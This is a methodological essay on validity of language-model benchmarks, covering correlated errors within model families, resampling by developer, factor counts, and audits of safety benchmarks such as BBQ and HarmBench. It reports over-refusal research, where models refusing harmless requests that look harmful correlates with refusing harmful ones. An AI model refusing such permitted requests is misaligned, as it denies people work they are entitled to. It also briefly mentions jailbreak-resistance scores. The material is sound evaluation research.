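*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For two related Llama models, the rate was 97%. In an analysis of 349 models, coming from the same company was associated with a rate 6.6 points higher, and sharing an architecture was associated with a rate 7.6 points higher.

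How closely the results of related models match depends on the test. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports that, within one family, models' results on individual items correlated 0.40 on the mathematics test GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found average correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them for 17 models that process images and text. Much of the 0.53 is probably due to questions that are hard for every model, so the 0.14 difference is a better guide to family resemblance than the 0.67 alone.

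For the link between a score and a criterion, the design effect depends on two within-family correlations, one for the scores and one for the prediction errors:

1 + (models per family − 1) × correlation of scores × correlation of errors

If the score and the outcome each have a within-family correlation of 0.6, twenty models in families of four have a design effect of 2.08 and provide about as much information as ten unrelated models.

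In practice, researchers rarely know these correlations, so they resample whole families:

1. Assign every model to a family or developer.
2. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Include every model from each family drawn, and recalculate the correlation.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

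Wang and colleagues treated the developer as the unit when they calculated an interval for the AgentHarm correlation of 0.72, which rested on 19 models from eight developers. The interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. A standard formula that treats the 19 models as independent would give about 0.38 to 0.89. The two methods also differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests how much wider the interval becomes when the unit is the developer. The result also depended on two models that had no valid AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would have run from −0.22 to 0.90 and included zero.

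Resampling by developer instead of by model can widen or narrow an interval. Wang and colleagues also measured how much more strongly AgentHarm tracked jailbreak resistance than it tracked avoidance of blackmail and leaking. Resampling models gave an interval of 0.07 to 1.10 for that difference, and resampling developers gave 0.00 to 1.10. For a similar contrast involving the knowledge score, resampling models gave −1.48 to −0.49, and resampling developers gave a slightly narrower interval of −1.49 to −0.59.

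Methods that rely on groups tend to understate uncertainty when there are few groups, so a narrower interval doesn't necessarily mean a more precise estimate. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, and says that with 11 to 20, tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. With only eight developers, even the interval of 0.17 to 0.97 may be too narrow.

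Published results for the Epoch Capabilities Index have the same problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.934 between the index and ratings from Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Its confidence interval, 0.889 to 0.962, comes from a formula that assumes independent models, and its width implies about 50 of them. If those models provided only as much information as 15 independent ones, the interval would be about 0.81 to 0.98, so the correlation would still be strong but the estimate would be much less precise.

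Grouping models is partly a matter of judgement. Zhu merged different settings of the same model, which reduced 96 cases to 89 and barely changed the interval for the gain from using several factors. This is the mildest form of grouping, since many of the 89 could still share a developer. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) grouped 148 models into 96 families by the first part of their names, but models with different names can share a base model. On the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues studied, who contributed a model explained about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than architecture did. Even models from different developers are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models agree more on their mistakes.

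Under the plan for the word-problem score, the researcher calculates intervals by resampling one model at a time. This would make the intervals too narrow if the twenty added models came from, say, five developers. The researcher should resample developers instead, and would learn more from adding one model by a sixth developer than from adding another variant by one of the five.

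## Check whether one number is enough

Giving each model a single score implies one ranking for every purpose. In the formula behind the ECI, a model with a higher capability has a higher predicted score on every benchmark, so the formula treats any reversal as noise. Models C and D in the table of word problems each solved three problems, but only one of those was the same. If further testing showed that C is reliably better at one kind of problem and D at another, a single number could not represent both facts.

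Researchers can look for this problem in two ways. In a structural test, they check whether one factor accounts for the correlations between benchmarks. In a predictive test, they leave out one benchmark and use the rest to calculate both a single number and a set of several numbers. They then compare how well the single number and the set predict models' results on the omitted benchmark.

### Counting factors with parallel analysis

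The usual structural test is parallel analysis, which John Horn published in 1965. It uses eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation in a table lies along each of its dimensions. Each standardised benchmark contributes one unit of variance, so the eigenvalues for 12 benchmarks add up to 12. If all 12 were perfectly correlated, the first eigenvalue would be 12 and the rest 0. If they were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be close to 1, but chance correlations in a limited sample would push some of them higher. Parallel analysis estimates how much higher:

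1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real table and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Fill a table of the same size with unrelated random numbers and do the same.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, and for each position in the order find the value that only 5% of the random tables exceed.
4. Compare the real eigenvalues with these thresholds in order, and keep factors until one falls short.

Parallel analysis can miss a real second ability that is closely related to the first. Suppose three mathematics benchmarks and three coding benchmarks correlate 0.8 within each subject and 0.7 between subjects. The eigenvalues are 4.7, 0.5 and four values of 0.2. The 0.5 reflects a real difference between mathematics and coding, but random tables would give a second eigenvalue slightly above 1, so the method would keep only one factor. Testing more models wouldn't help, because the second eigenvalue from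 random tables would approach 1 without falling below it. A fairer test for a second factor compares the real data with simulated tables that already contain one general factor of the same strength.

### Three factors, one or five

Charles Spearman introduced the idea of a general factor in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Early studies of language models found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three in the results of 29 models and named them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), the fit of this three-factor model was below the usual standards, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few cases. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to separate abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence in the results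 of 591 models, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, plus one narrower factor.

Later studies have found different numbers of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the total variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Kearns also used parallel analysis and kept five factors for 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. With thousands of models, chance correlations are tiny, so a factor can pass with a much smaller eigenvalue. The number of factors therefore depends on the number of models and the choice of tests as well as on what the models can do.

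### A leaderboard on which the two tests disagree

Zhu ran both tests on data from a leaderboard that the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes. Four of its twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or tasks with many steps. One of them, GDPval, rates the quality of professional work by comparing models' outputs. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measure anything that a general score misses. The analysis used the 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting) that had results on all twelve benchmarks. The plan predates the data by 59 minutes, according to the timestamps on Zhu's own files, but Zhu deposited the plan publicly only later.

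The structural test found one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Adjusting the benchmarks for release date still left only one factor, so under the rule set in advance there was no separate economic factor.

That is weak evidence against a distinct economic ability. The twelve eigenvalues add up to 12, and the first was 9.53, which left only 2.47 for the other eleven. The second would have passed only if it made up at least 64% of that remainder.

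A one-factor solution assigns all the common variance to its factor by definition, so Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half the variation in models' scores on it (R² = 0.505).

With three factors and an adjustment for date, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same factor, from 0.50 to 1.01. But two other benchmarks also had high loadings on that factor, both higher than those of two economic benchmarks. They were AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, at 0.69, and Terminal-Bench Hard, which the plan had counted as economic and the paper moved to scientific coding, at 0.82. "Economic" is therefore a doubtful name for the factor. Also, no criterion had selected three factors. Parallel analysis selected one, and a statistic that balances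 fit against the number of parameters was best with four.

To test prediction, Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and re-estimated the factors from the other eleven, using only the training models. Three factors predicted the missing results better than one index did, with an average squared error lower by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), in units where each benchmark's variance is 1.

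The paper describes that one index in two ways. Its methods section names the first factor alone, while its formulas and results table use the plain average of the other benchmarks. The typical errors it reports show which is right:

- Against the plain average: 0.474² − 0.433² = 0.037
- Against the first factor alone: 0.950² − 0.433² = 0.715

The published gain is therefore measured against the plain average. The first factor predicted much less well than a factor that dominates the table should, probably because the scoring formula ignored the strong correlations between the factors. When used alone, such a score mostly reflects what its factor does not share with the other two.

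A gain of 0.037 is about a sixth of the squared error that the average left. Several things limit what it shows:

- **The method of prediction matters.** Zhu used ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average on all four benchmarks, raising the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods were also less accurate overall, and 96 cases are few for them, so they may simply have overfitted. Still, the gain is not robust.
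- **Related benchmarks stayed among the predictors.** When Zhu predicted GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks were still in the data. A plain average gives them 3/11 of the weight, but a regression on several factors can give them more. Leaving out all four at once would be a stricter test, and Zhu did not run it.
- **The gain is not specific to economic benchmarks.** On the other eight, the average gain was slightly larger, at 0.048.
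- **The baseline had fixed weights.** A plain average counts every benchmark equally, even a noisy one. A single index with better weights might have achieved part of the gain without any extra dimensions.

The choice of three factors mattered less, since the gain was positive with two factors (0.021) through five (0.059). The plain average does seem to miss something that linear methods can use, but the study doesn't show that it is an ability to do economic work.

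### Good fit and good prediction

A structure can also fit well but predict badly. Hardy and colleagues fitted six structures to models' answers on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, then used each to predict held-out answers. The fit error in the table is the root mean square error of approximation, a standard measure. Researchers usually consider a value of 0.06 or less good.

| Structure | Fit error | AUC on held-out answers | Mean absolute error |
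|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

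The structure with the best fit was the second worst at prediction. Flexible structures also fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random, so good fit alone is weak evidence that the factors are real. The team prefers a structure with a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors, which predicted best and fitted nearly as well as any.

However, unrelated factors for each benchmark, with no general factor, did almost as well. This is probably because the models had answered other items from the same benchmarks, so the predictions could rely mostly on each benchmark's own factor. Only a test that leaves out whole benchmarks, like Zhu's, can show whether a general factor carries over to new ones.

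### Is the general factor just date or size?

Newer and larger models tend to do better on everything, and that alone could produce a general factor. Three studies removed one of these trends and measured what was left.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used results for 19 models on five benchmarks. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. The other two rows come from Zhu and Kearns.

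| Study | Trend removed | Measure of generality | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Number of parameters | Average rank correlation between subtasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The rows use different measures, so they aren't comparable, and Zhu's drop is very uncertain. But in each study, most of the shared variation remained. Models that score well for their age or size on one test tend to do so on others.

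Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since models began to reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four released from September 2024 onward. Four models are far too few for this comparison, because random numbers for four models on four benchmarks would give the first component a share of roughly 60%.

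Kearns makes the strongest case that the general factor is a stand-in for model size. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 subtasks gave one dominant factor, with 72% of the common variance, and parameter count accounted for 47% of the variation in models' scores on it. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which converts each subtask's accuracy to a scale that allows for guessing and for an S-shaped rise, and lets each capability depend on the logarithm of the parameter count. This model gave three factors instead, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, and Kearns concluded that size had created the illusion of a general capability.

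The results don't support that conclusion well. When Kearns converted the scores without adjusting for size, the split was almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the conversion broke up the dominant factor, and the size adjustment contributed little. All three new factors still correlated with size. These shares also depend on the choice of rotation. Zhu at first attributed the fall from 72% to 41% to the size adjustment, and based the 15-point pass mark for the date adjustment on that reading before recognising the mistake.

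A more basic objection is that size and training may cause general ability, in which case a good measure of that ability should correlate with them. A vocabulary test doesn't measure schooling just because years of schooling predict vocabulary. As Zhu acknowledges, adjusting for date or size removes real progress along with any accidental trend. These adjustments can show whether a score is more informative than the date or the parameter count, and in the three studies it mostly was.

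Kearns also tested the structured model's predictions. For each subtask, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, learned how those capabilities related to the lowest 80% of scores on the left-out subtask, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for parameter count alone.

The advantage over principal components could easily be chance (p = 0.637). The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and a fair coin would give at least 12 heads in 19 tosses about 18% of the time. About 70% of the difference came from a single subtask, Temporal sequences, which lists what a person did at various times of day and asks when they could have done something else. Without it, the averages would have been 0.89 and 0.99. Both methods used five dimensions, so the comparison is between ways of estimating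 several capabilities and doesn't test whether one would have been enough. The error for parameter count was much larger, which suggests that benchmark results contain useful information that model size doesn't.

### What a single index hides

The case for a single index is that models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, though Epoch's notes on the analysis swap these two figures. Epoch also warns that testing models from a wide range of dates inflates the correlations. In Zhu's data, a plain average explained 77% of the variation on economic benchmarks it left out. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, but they find that it predicts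 benchmark scores well.

How much the remainder matters depends on which models the user is comparing. If predictions and results are roughly normally distributed, Zhu's errors imply the following shares of pairs in the right order on a typical economic benchmark:

| Models compared | Plain average | Three factors |
|---|---|---|
| The full range | 84% | 86% |
| A group with half the spread in results | 60% | 67% |

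The second row assumes that the errors stay the same size in the narrower group. The extra factors hardly change the ranking for someone tracking general progress over several years. But for a company choosing between this year's best models, the plain average would be only a little better than a coin toss, and the extra factors would help noticeably.

Hardy and colleagues found similar instability at the top. Their ranking of models by the general factor correlated 0.86 with the published ranking, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Their estimates also adjusted for each model's size and contributor, which may explain some of the movement.

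An index can hide how one developer's models differ from others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it had positive weights. The second had positive weights for agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and negative weights for vision and hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". The second component was only borderline in parallel analysis, however. Epoch AI had also filled gaps in the data with results from similar models, which may have exaggerated the similarities within model families.

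Epoch AI has since published separate indices for particular fields. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method, which keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates a model's capability from its results in one field, such as mathematics. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. The method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace, so these indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at coding. An index can also be based on as few as two benchmarks.

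Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applies these indices to successive Claude models. Most generations did better at software engineering than their general index implied, and this repeated pattern is more convincing than a single gap between two noisy scores. The shortfall in math may be closing, since the math scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general index. An older model's profile may therefore not hold for newer models.

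Estimating a separate ability for each of these fields all at once is harder, because most of the ECI's table is empty and many combinations of abilities and loadings can fit it equally well. The researcher then has to add assumptions, such as that each release in a family improves on the last, and check whether repeated fits give the same abilities.

Even a strong general factor does not explain why models that are good at one thing are good at others. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives results on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. On tasks that developers had neglected, however, a general score would still predict results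 well in the deep world and might fail to in the contingent one. An unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for could test this, but outsiders rarely know what the training data contain.

### Reporting one number, several or both

The right choice depends on how people will use the scores, as well as on the number of factors.

| What to report | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| One number | Several factors predict left-out benchmarks no better than the best single index, even among models released at about the same time, and the errors show no pattern by developer or subject |
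| Several numbers | Each one predicts a left-out benchmark or an outside criterion better than the general index does, with all similar benchmarks removed from the predictors, and the same abilities appear in other model families |
| Both | The general index predicts most of the variation, and a model's departures from it recur on new items and are large enough to change a decision |

On current evidence, most capability leaderboards are best served by reporting both a general index and some separate scores. The index is a good guide to broad differences between models, but Claude's record in software engineering suggests that some departures from it persist. The evidence for any particular list of separate abilities is much weaker, so it is safer to name the extra scores after their benchmarks than to call them "reasoning" or "economic ability".

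An index for a particular use doesn't need to correspond to a factor. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes an engineering index made up of 30% engineering knowledge, 20% science, 20% reasoning, 15% agentic coding and 15% agentic knowledge work. Whether those parts measure five abilities or one, the index would be useful to an engineering firm if it predicted the quality of engineering work better than a general index did. Such an index can also show the strengths of a specialised model, which may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

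Several numbers also need more data than one, because differences between scores are noisier than the scores themselves. If two scores are equally variable and equally reliable, the reliability of the difference between them is

(reliability of each score − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

Suppose a mathematics score and a coding score each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate 0.8. The reliability of the difference between them is (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so half the variation in whether models seem better at mathematics or at coding would be noise. If the correlation stayed at 0.8, raising that reliability to 0.8 would require each score to have a reliability of 0.96, and so each test to be more than two and a half times as long. In practice the tests would need to be longer still, because reducing the noise also raises the correlation.

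## Check what a safety score measures

Capability benchmarks tend to rank models in similar orders, so even a plain average of them predicts a good deal. Safety benchmarks often rank models in unrelated or opposite orders. When two safety benchmarks agree, it may be because the same AI grader marked both or because more capable models do better on both, rather than because of safety. A researcher therefore needs to find out what produces a safety score before using it to predict anything.

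### Campbell and Fiske's test

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate what a test measures from how it measures it. The researcher measures at least two concepts, each by at least two methods, and correlates every pair of results. Two measures of the same concept should agree strongly even when their methods differ (convergent validity), and more strongly than measures of different concepts do (discriminant validity). If tests of different concepts agree closely because they share a method, that agreement is a method effect.

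The table shows invented correlations for two concepts, refusing harmful requests and avoiding social stereotypes. Each concept has a multiple-choice test and a test with written answers that an AI grader marks.

| Pair of tests | What they share | If the tests measure the concepts | If the tests measure the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (multiple choice) and refusal (written) | Concept | 0.70 | 0.20 |
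| Stereotypes (multiple choice) and stereotypes (written) | Concept | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Refusal (multiple choice) and stereotypes (multiple choice) | Format | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Refusal (written) and stereotypes (written) | Format | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Refusal (multiple choice) and stereotypes (written) | Neither | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Refusal (written) and stereotypes (multiple choice) | Neither | 0.20 | 0.10 |

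The last column rules out a general safety trait, because the two refusal tests are barely correlated. A researcher who had only the two written tests might take a correlation of 0.70 as evidence of such a trait.

### Agreement among 56 benchmarks

Benchmark makers rarely design tests in such tidy sets, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the method to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks, and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as reasoning, refusal or bias.

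They first dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. On four of these, the best model barely beat the median one. On the other four, scores depended on how models formatted their answers. One of those four included an instruction to reply with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two-word answers, and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks for the same concept agreed more than safety benchmarks for the same concept, by 0.29 on average. Within refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe text), many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. But leaving summarisation aside, two benchmarks for the same capability agreed no more than two benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. The capability benchmarks therefore had convergent validity but not discriminant validity,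 as one would expect if a strong general factor lies behind them all.

Low agreement doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues warn that a safety concept may have many sides, and compare it to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, that don't have to rise and fall together. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) goes further and calls validity across benchmarks an ill-posed question for safety, because the benchmarks target different harms rather than a single competence.

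But if this defence is right and bias has many aspects, a good result on one bias benchmark is evidence about only one of them, and each benchmark needs its own validation. A developer then can't use a single benchmark to support a general claim that a model is unbiased.

The clearest pattern among the safety benchmarks was that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that look harmful (over-refusal), such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Scores on refusal and over-refusal benchmarks correlated −0.42 on average. The correlation was −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones, so the trade-off persists but may be weakening.

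Desai and colleagues also tested pairs of benchmarks item by item. They fitted one Rasch model with a single latent trait for both benchmarks and another with a separate trait for each, then compared how well the two models predicted held-out answers. Separate traits raised the AUC by 0.012 on average for benchmarks that shared a capability concept, by 0.032 for those that shared a safety concept, and by 0.062 for refusal paired with over-refusal. Refusal and over-refusal could still be related. In a Rasch model, success on every item rises with the trait, so a single trait also fails when two benchmarks are exact opposites.

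### Concept or format?

To look for method effects, Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how strongly each pair among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would correlate. The predictors were whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers matched against a key, and free text marked by an AI grader. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When they classified formats only by whether an AI grader did the marking, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

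They then re-marked four of the benchmarks with a different AI grader, and the result hardly changed. So the result doesn't depend on one grader's quirks, although any errors that AI graders share would remain.

A bigger problem is that concept and format largely overlap in these data. All but one of the refusal benchmarks use an AI grader, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. When two AI-graded refusal benchmarks agree, the regression can't separate the effect of refusal from the effect of the grader. It has to rely on the single multiple-choice refusal benchmark, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests, and on the comparison between reasoning and comprehension, which are hard to distinguish. The finding is a good reason to suspect that graders influence scores, but it isn't a clean estimate of how much.

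The bias benchmarks allow a better test because several of them score race and gender separately. If "gender bias" names a real property, gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than race and gender scores from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly, by an average of 0.72. Since no correlation can exceed 1, scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks must have correlated at 0.28 or less on average.

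This could be a method effect, or each benchmark could be measuring a different kind of bias. For example, one tests whether models rely on stereotypes when a question can't be answered, while another tests whether their predictions of people's income differ by group. Either way, a score labelled "gender bias" depends more on the choice of benchmark than on the group it concerns.

A researcher with a new safety test can separate the effect of the concept on scores from the effect of the format by varying both. For a refusal score, the researcher could give models the same harmful requests as multiple-choice questions and as open prompts, then have two unrelated graders mark the replies. Adding a reasoning test in both formats would complete Campbell and Fiske's design.

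### Safety scores that track capability

Safety tests may also agree because they reflect capability. In *Safetywashing*, the first broad study of this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of a set of ordinary benchmarks, then correlated it with each safety benchmark. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Both were higher than the average correlation between the capability benchmarks themselves, which was 0.68.

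A developer could therefore improve many safety scores just by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They describe it as an example of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things differ because they have different names.

One of their examples comes from calibration in the everyday sense, meaning whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. For yes-or-no outcomes it has two parts:

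Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the stated confidence and p is how often the model is right when it states that confidence. Only the first part concerns calibration. Suppose one model always says 60% and is right 60% of the time, while another always says 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for a measure based on the first part alone.

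Ren and colleagues also found that resistance to three kinds of jailbreak correlated negatively with capability, at between −0.28 and −0.43. With 26 models, even the usual formula, which assumes the models are independent, gives an interval of about −0.63 to 0.08 around a correlation of −0.31, so some of these results could be due to chance.

The correlations were much stronger for WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or launch cyberattacks. Wrong answers count as safe on this test, and scores on its three parts correlated between −0.81 and −0.88 with capability. A correlation of −0.88 is as strong as one of 0.88, and a model can do well on WMDP simply because it is weak. Ren and colleagues concluded that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, since more capable models get worse scores, but a researcher checking discriminant validity should ignore the sign, as Desai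 and colleagues did.

These figures describe the models of early 2024, but the advice to report every safety benchmark's correlation with capability still holds. Neither a high nor a low correlation establishes whether the benchmark is valid. More knowledgeable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, in which case a good test of truthfulness should correlate with capability, and a low correlation could come from noise. It is more useful to test the safety score's incremental validity, meaning whether it predicts some safety outcome better than a capability score would.

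### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Answering "John" may reflect a stereotype, but it may also reflect poor reasoning.

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ignoring sign, the average correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23. As a control, they ran the same comparison on an over-refusal benchmark, which correlated much more strongly with its own group than with any capability.

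*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, reached the same result with a different method. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional IRT model to 100 models' answers on 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. The fit produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. BBQ scores correlated 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and −0.06 with the safety dimension. The 0.85 could be inflated, because Ai2 used BBQ items to estimate both dimensions. The same overlap should also have raised the safety correlation, which makes its near-zero value more striking.

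The earlier results from Ren and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in combining two kinds of questions. Half of BBQ consists of ambiguous questions like the one about the gym, and the other half adds the information needed to answer. Scores correlated −0.37 with capability on the ambiguous half and 0.77 on the other half. The accuracy that Desai and colleagues used averages the two halves, so reporting them separately would be an easy improvement.

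This matters because developers rely on BBQ. According to Desai and colleagues, accuracy on BBQ was the only bias benchmark result that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Taking HarmBench apart

Even a benchmark for a single behaviour may measure a mix of things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited the part of the public leaderboard HELM Safety that covers refusing harmful requests. Three of the four relevant datasets were close to saturation, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average of 67%.

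The audit covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text such as song lyrics. Two AI graders rated each reply, and a model passed an item only if both gave its reply full marks. Stewart and colleagues then hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them with different IRT models. They did this five times and averaged the log-loss, where lower is better.

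| Model of the answers | Log-loss on hidden answers |
|---|---|
| One dimension, two parameters per item | 0.470 |
| One dimension, Rasch | 0.330 |
| One dimension, three parameters per item | 0.322 |
| Three named dimensions (direct, contextual, copyright), Rasch | 0.263 |
| Three named dimensions, two parameters per item | 0.258 |
| Seven named dimensions (types of harm) | 0.255 |

The 0.470 in the first row is not a fair baseline. The two-parameter model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the visible answers at least as well, but it fitted them far worse. Its AIC, a measure of misfit on the visible answers plus two points per parameter, was 8,648 points higher than the Rasch model's, and its extra parameters account for only 796 of those points. Most likely, the fitting went wrong. The team used py-irt, the program that did badly in Qu and colleagues' simulations,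 on a table with few models and many items, the kind of data that Jiang and colleagues warn about.

The fair comparisons are between log-losses of 0.322 for one dimension and 0.258 for three, or between 0.330 and 0.263 for the corresponding Rasch models. Three dimensions still predict better in both comparisons, and did so in all five splits. But one dimension captures most of the pattern. Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every answer would give a log-loss of about 0.634, and the best one-dimensional model improves on that by about five-sixths as much as the three-dimensional model does.

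The copyright items differ most from the rest. Copyright correlated 0.45 with direct requests and 0.60 with contextual ones, while direct and contextual requests correlated 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a song depends mostly on whether it memorised the song in training. A model that hasn't memorised the lyrics can pass without refusing the request. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright items were much less closely related to its safety dimension than the other items were. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, splitting the remaining ones into direct and contextual still helped, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293).

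The team hid only scattered answers, the weakest kind of split, so these findings don't show that the three dimensions would predict results on new items, on another benchmark or for new models. They also don't show whether the type of request or the type of harm matters more, since grouping the items by either one predicts about equally well.

### Do equally scored models pass the same items?

Stewart and colleagues also tested for differential item functioning, which occurs when models from two developers have the same overall score but different chances of passing a particular item. Test publishers use this check to find exam questions that favour one group of students over another of equal ability.

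When a score mixes different kinds of items, models with the same total can easily perform differently on particular items. Suppose one developer trains its models never to quote lyrics, and another focuses on dangerous requests hidden in long documents. A model from each could have the same HarmBench total, but the first would do better on copyright items and the second on contextual ones.

The check works as follows:

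1. Estimate each model's refusal tendency and sort the models into three bands, from low to high.
2. Within each band, compare the two developers' odds of passing the item. If six of eight models from one developer pass and two of four from the other do, the odds are 3 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 3.
3. Combine the odds ratios from the three bands into one.
4. Simulate 5,000 tables in which the developer makes no difference, and flag the item if its odds ratio is more extreme than the largest one in 95% of the simulated tables.

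Thirteen of the 398 items functioned differently for OpenAI's 21 models than for Anthropic's 11 when the models were matched on a single refusal score. Only one did when they were matched separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, as one would expect if the single score had combined different behaviours.

The drop doesn't prove that explanation because, as Stewart and colleagues point out, each separate score is calculated from the items being tested and can absorb a real difference between developers. Under a less strict cutoff, which compares each item only with its own simulated values, about 20 of the 398 items should exceed the cutoff by chance. The single score produced 94 and the three separate scores produced 50 in total, so smaller differences between developers seem to remain. Some of these could arise because models from the same developer are related, not independent.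 The badly fitted two-parameter model could also have added to the 13 flags, if the single score came from it.

The same check flagged no items when it compared closed models with models with published weights, although their average pass rates were 78% and 51%. An item shows differential item functioning when models from different groups have equal overall scores but pass that item at different rates, so a large gap in average safety doesn't produce it.

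### Three factors or three kinds of grader?

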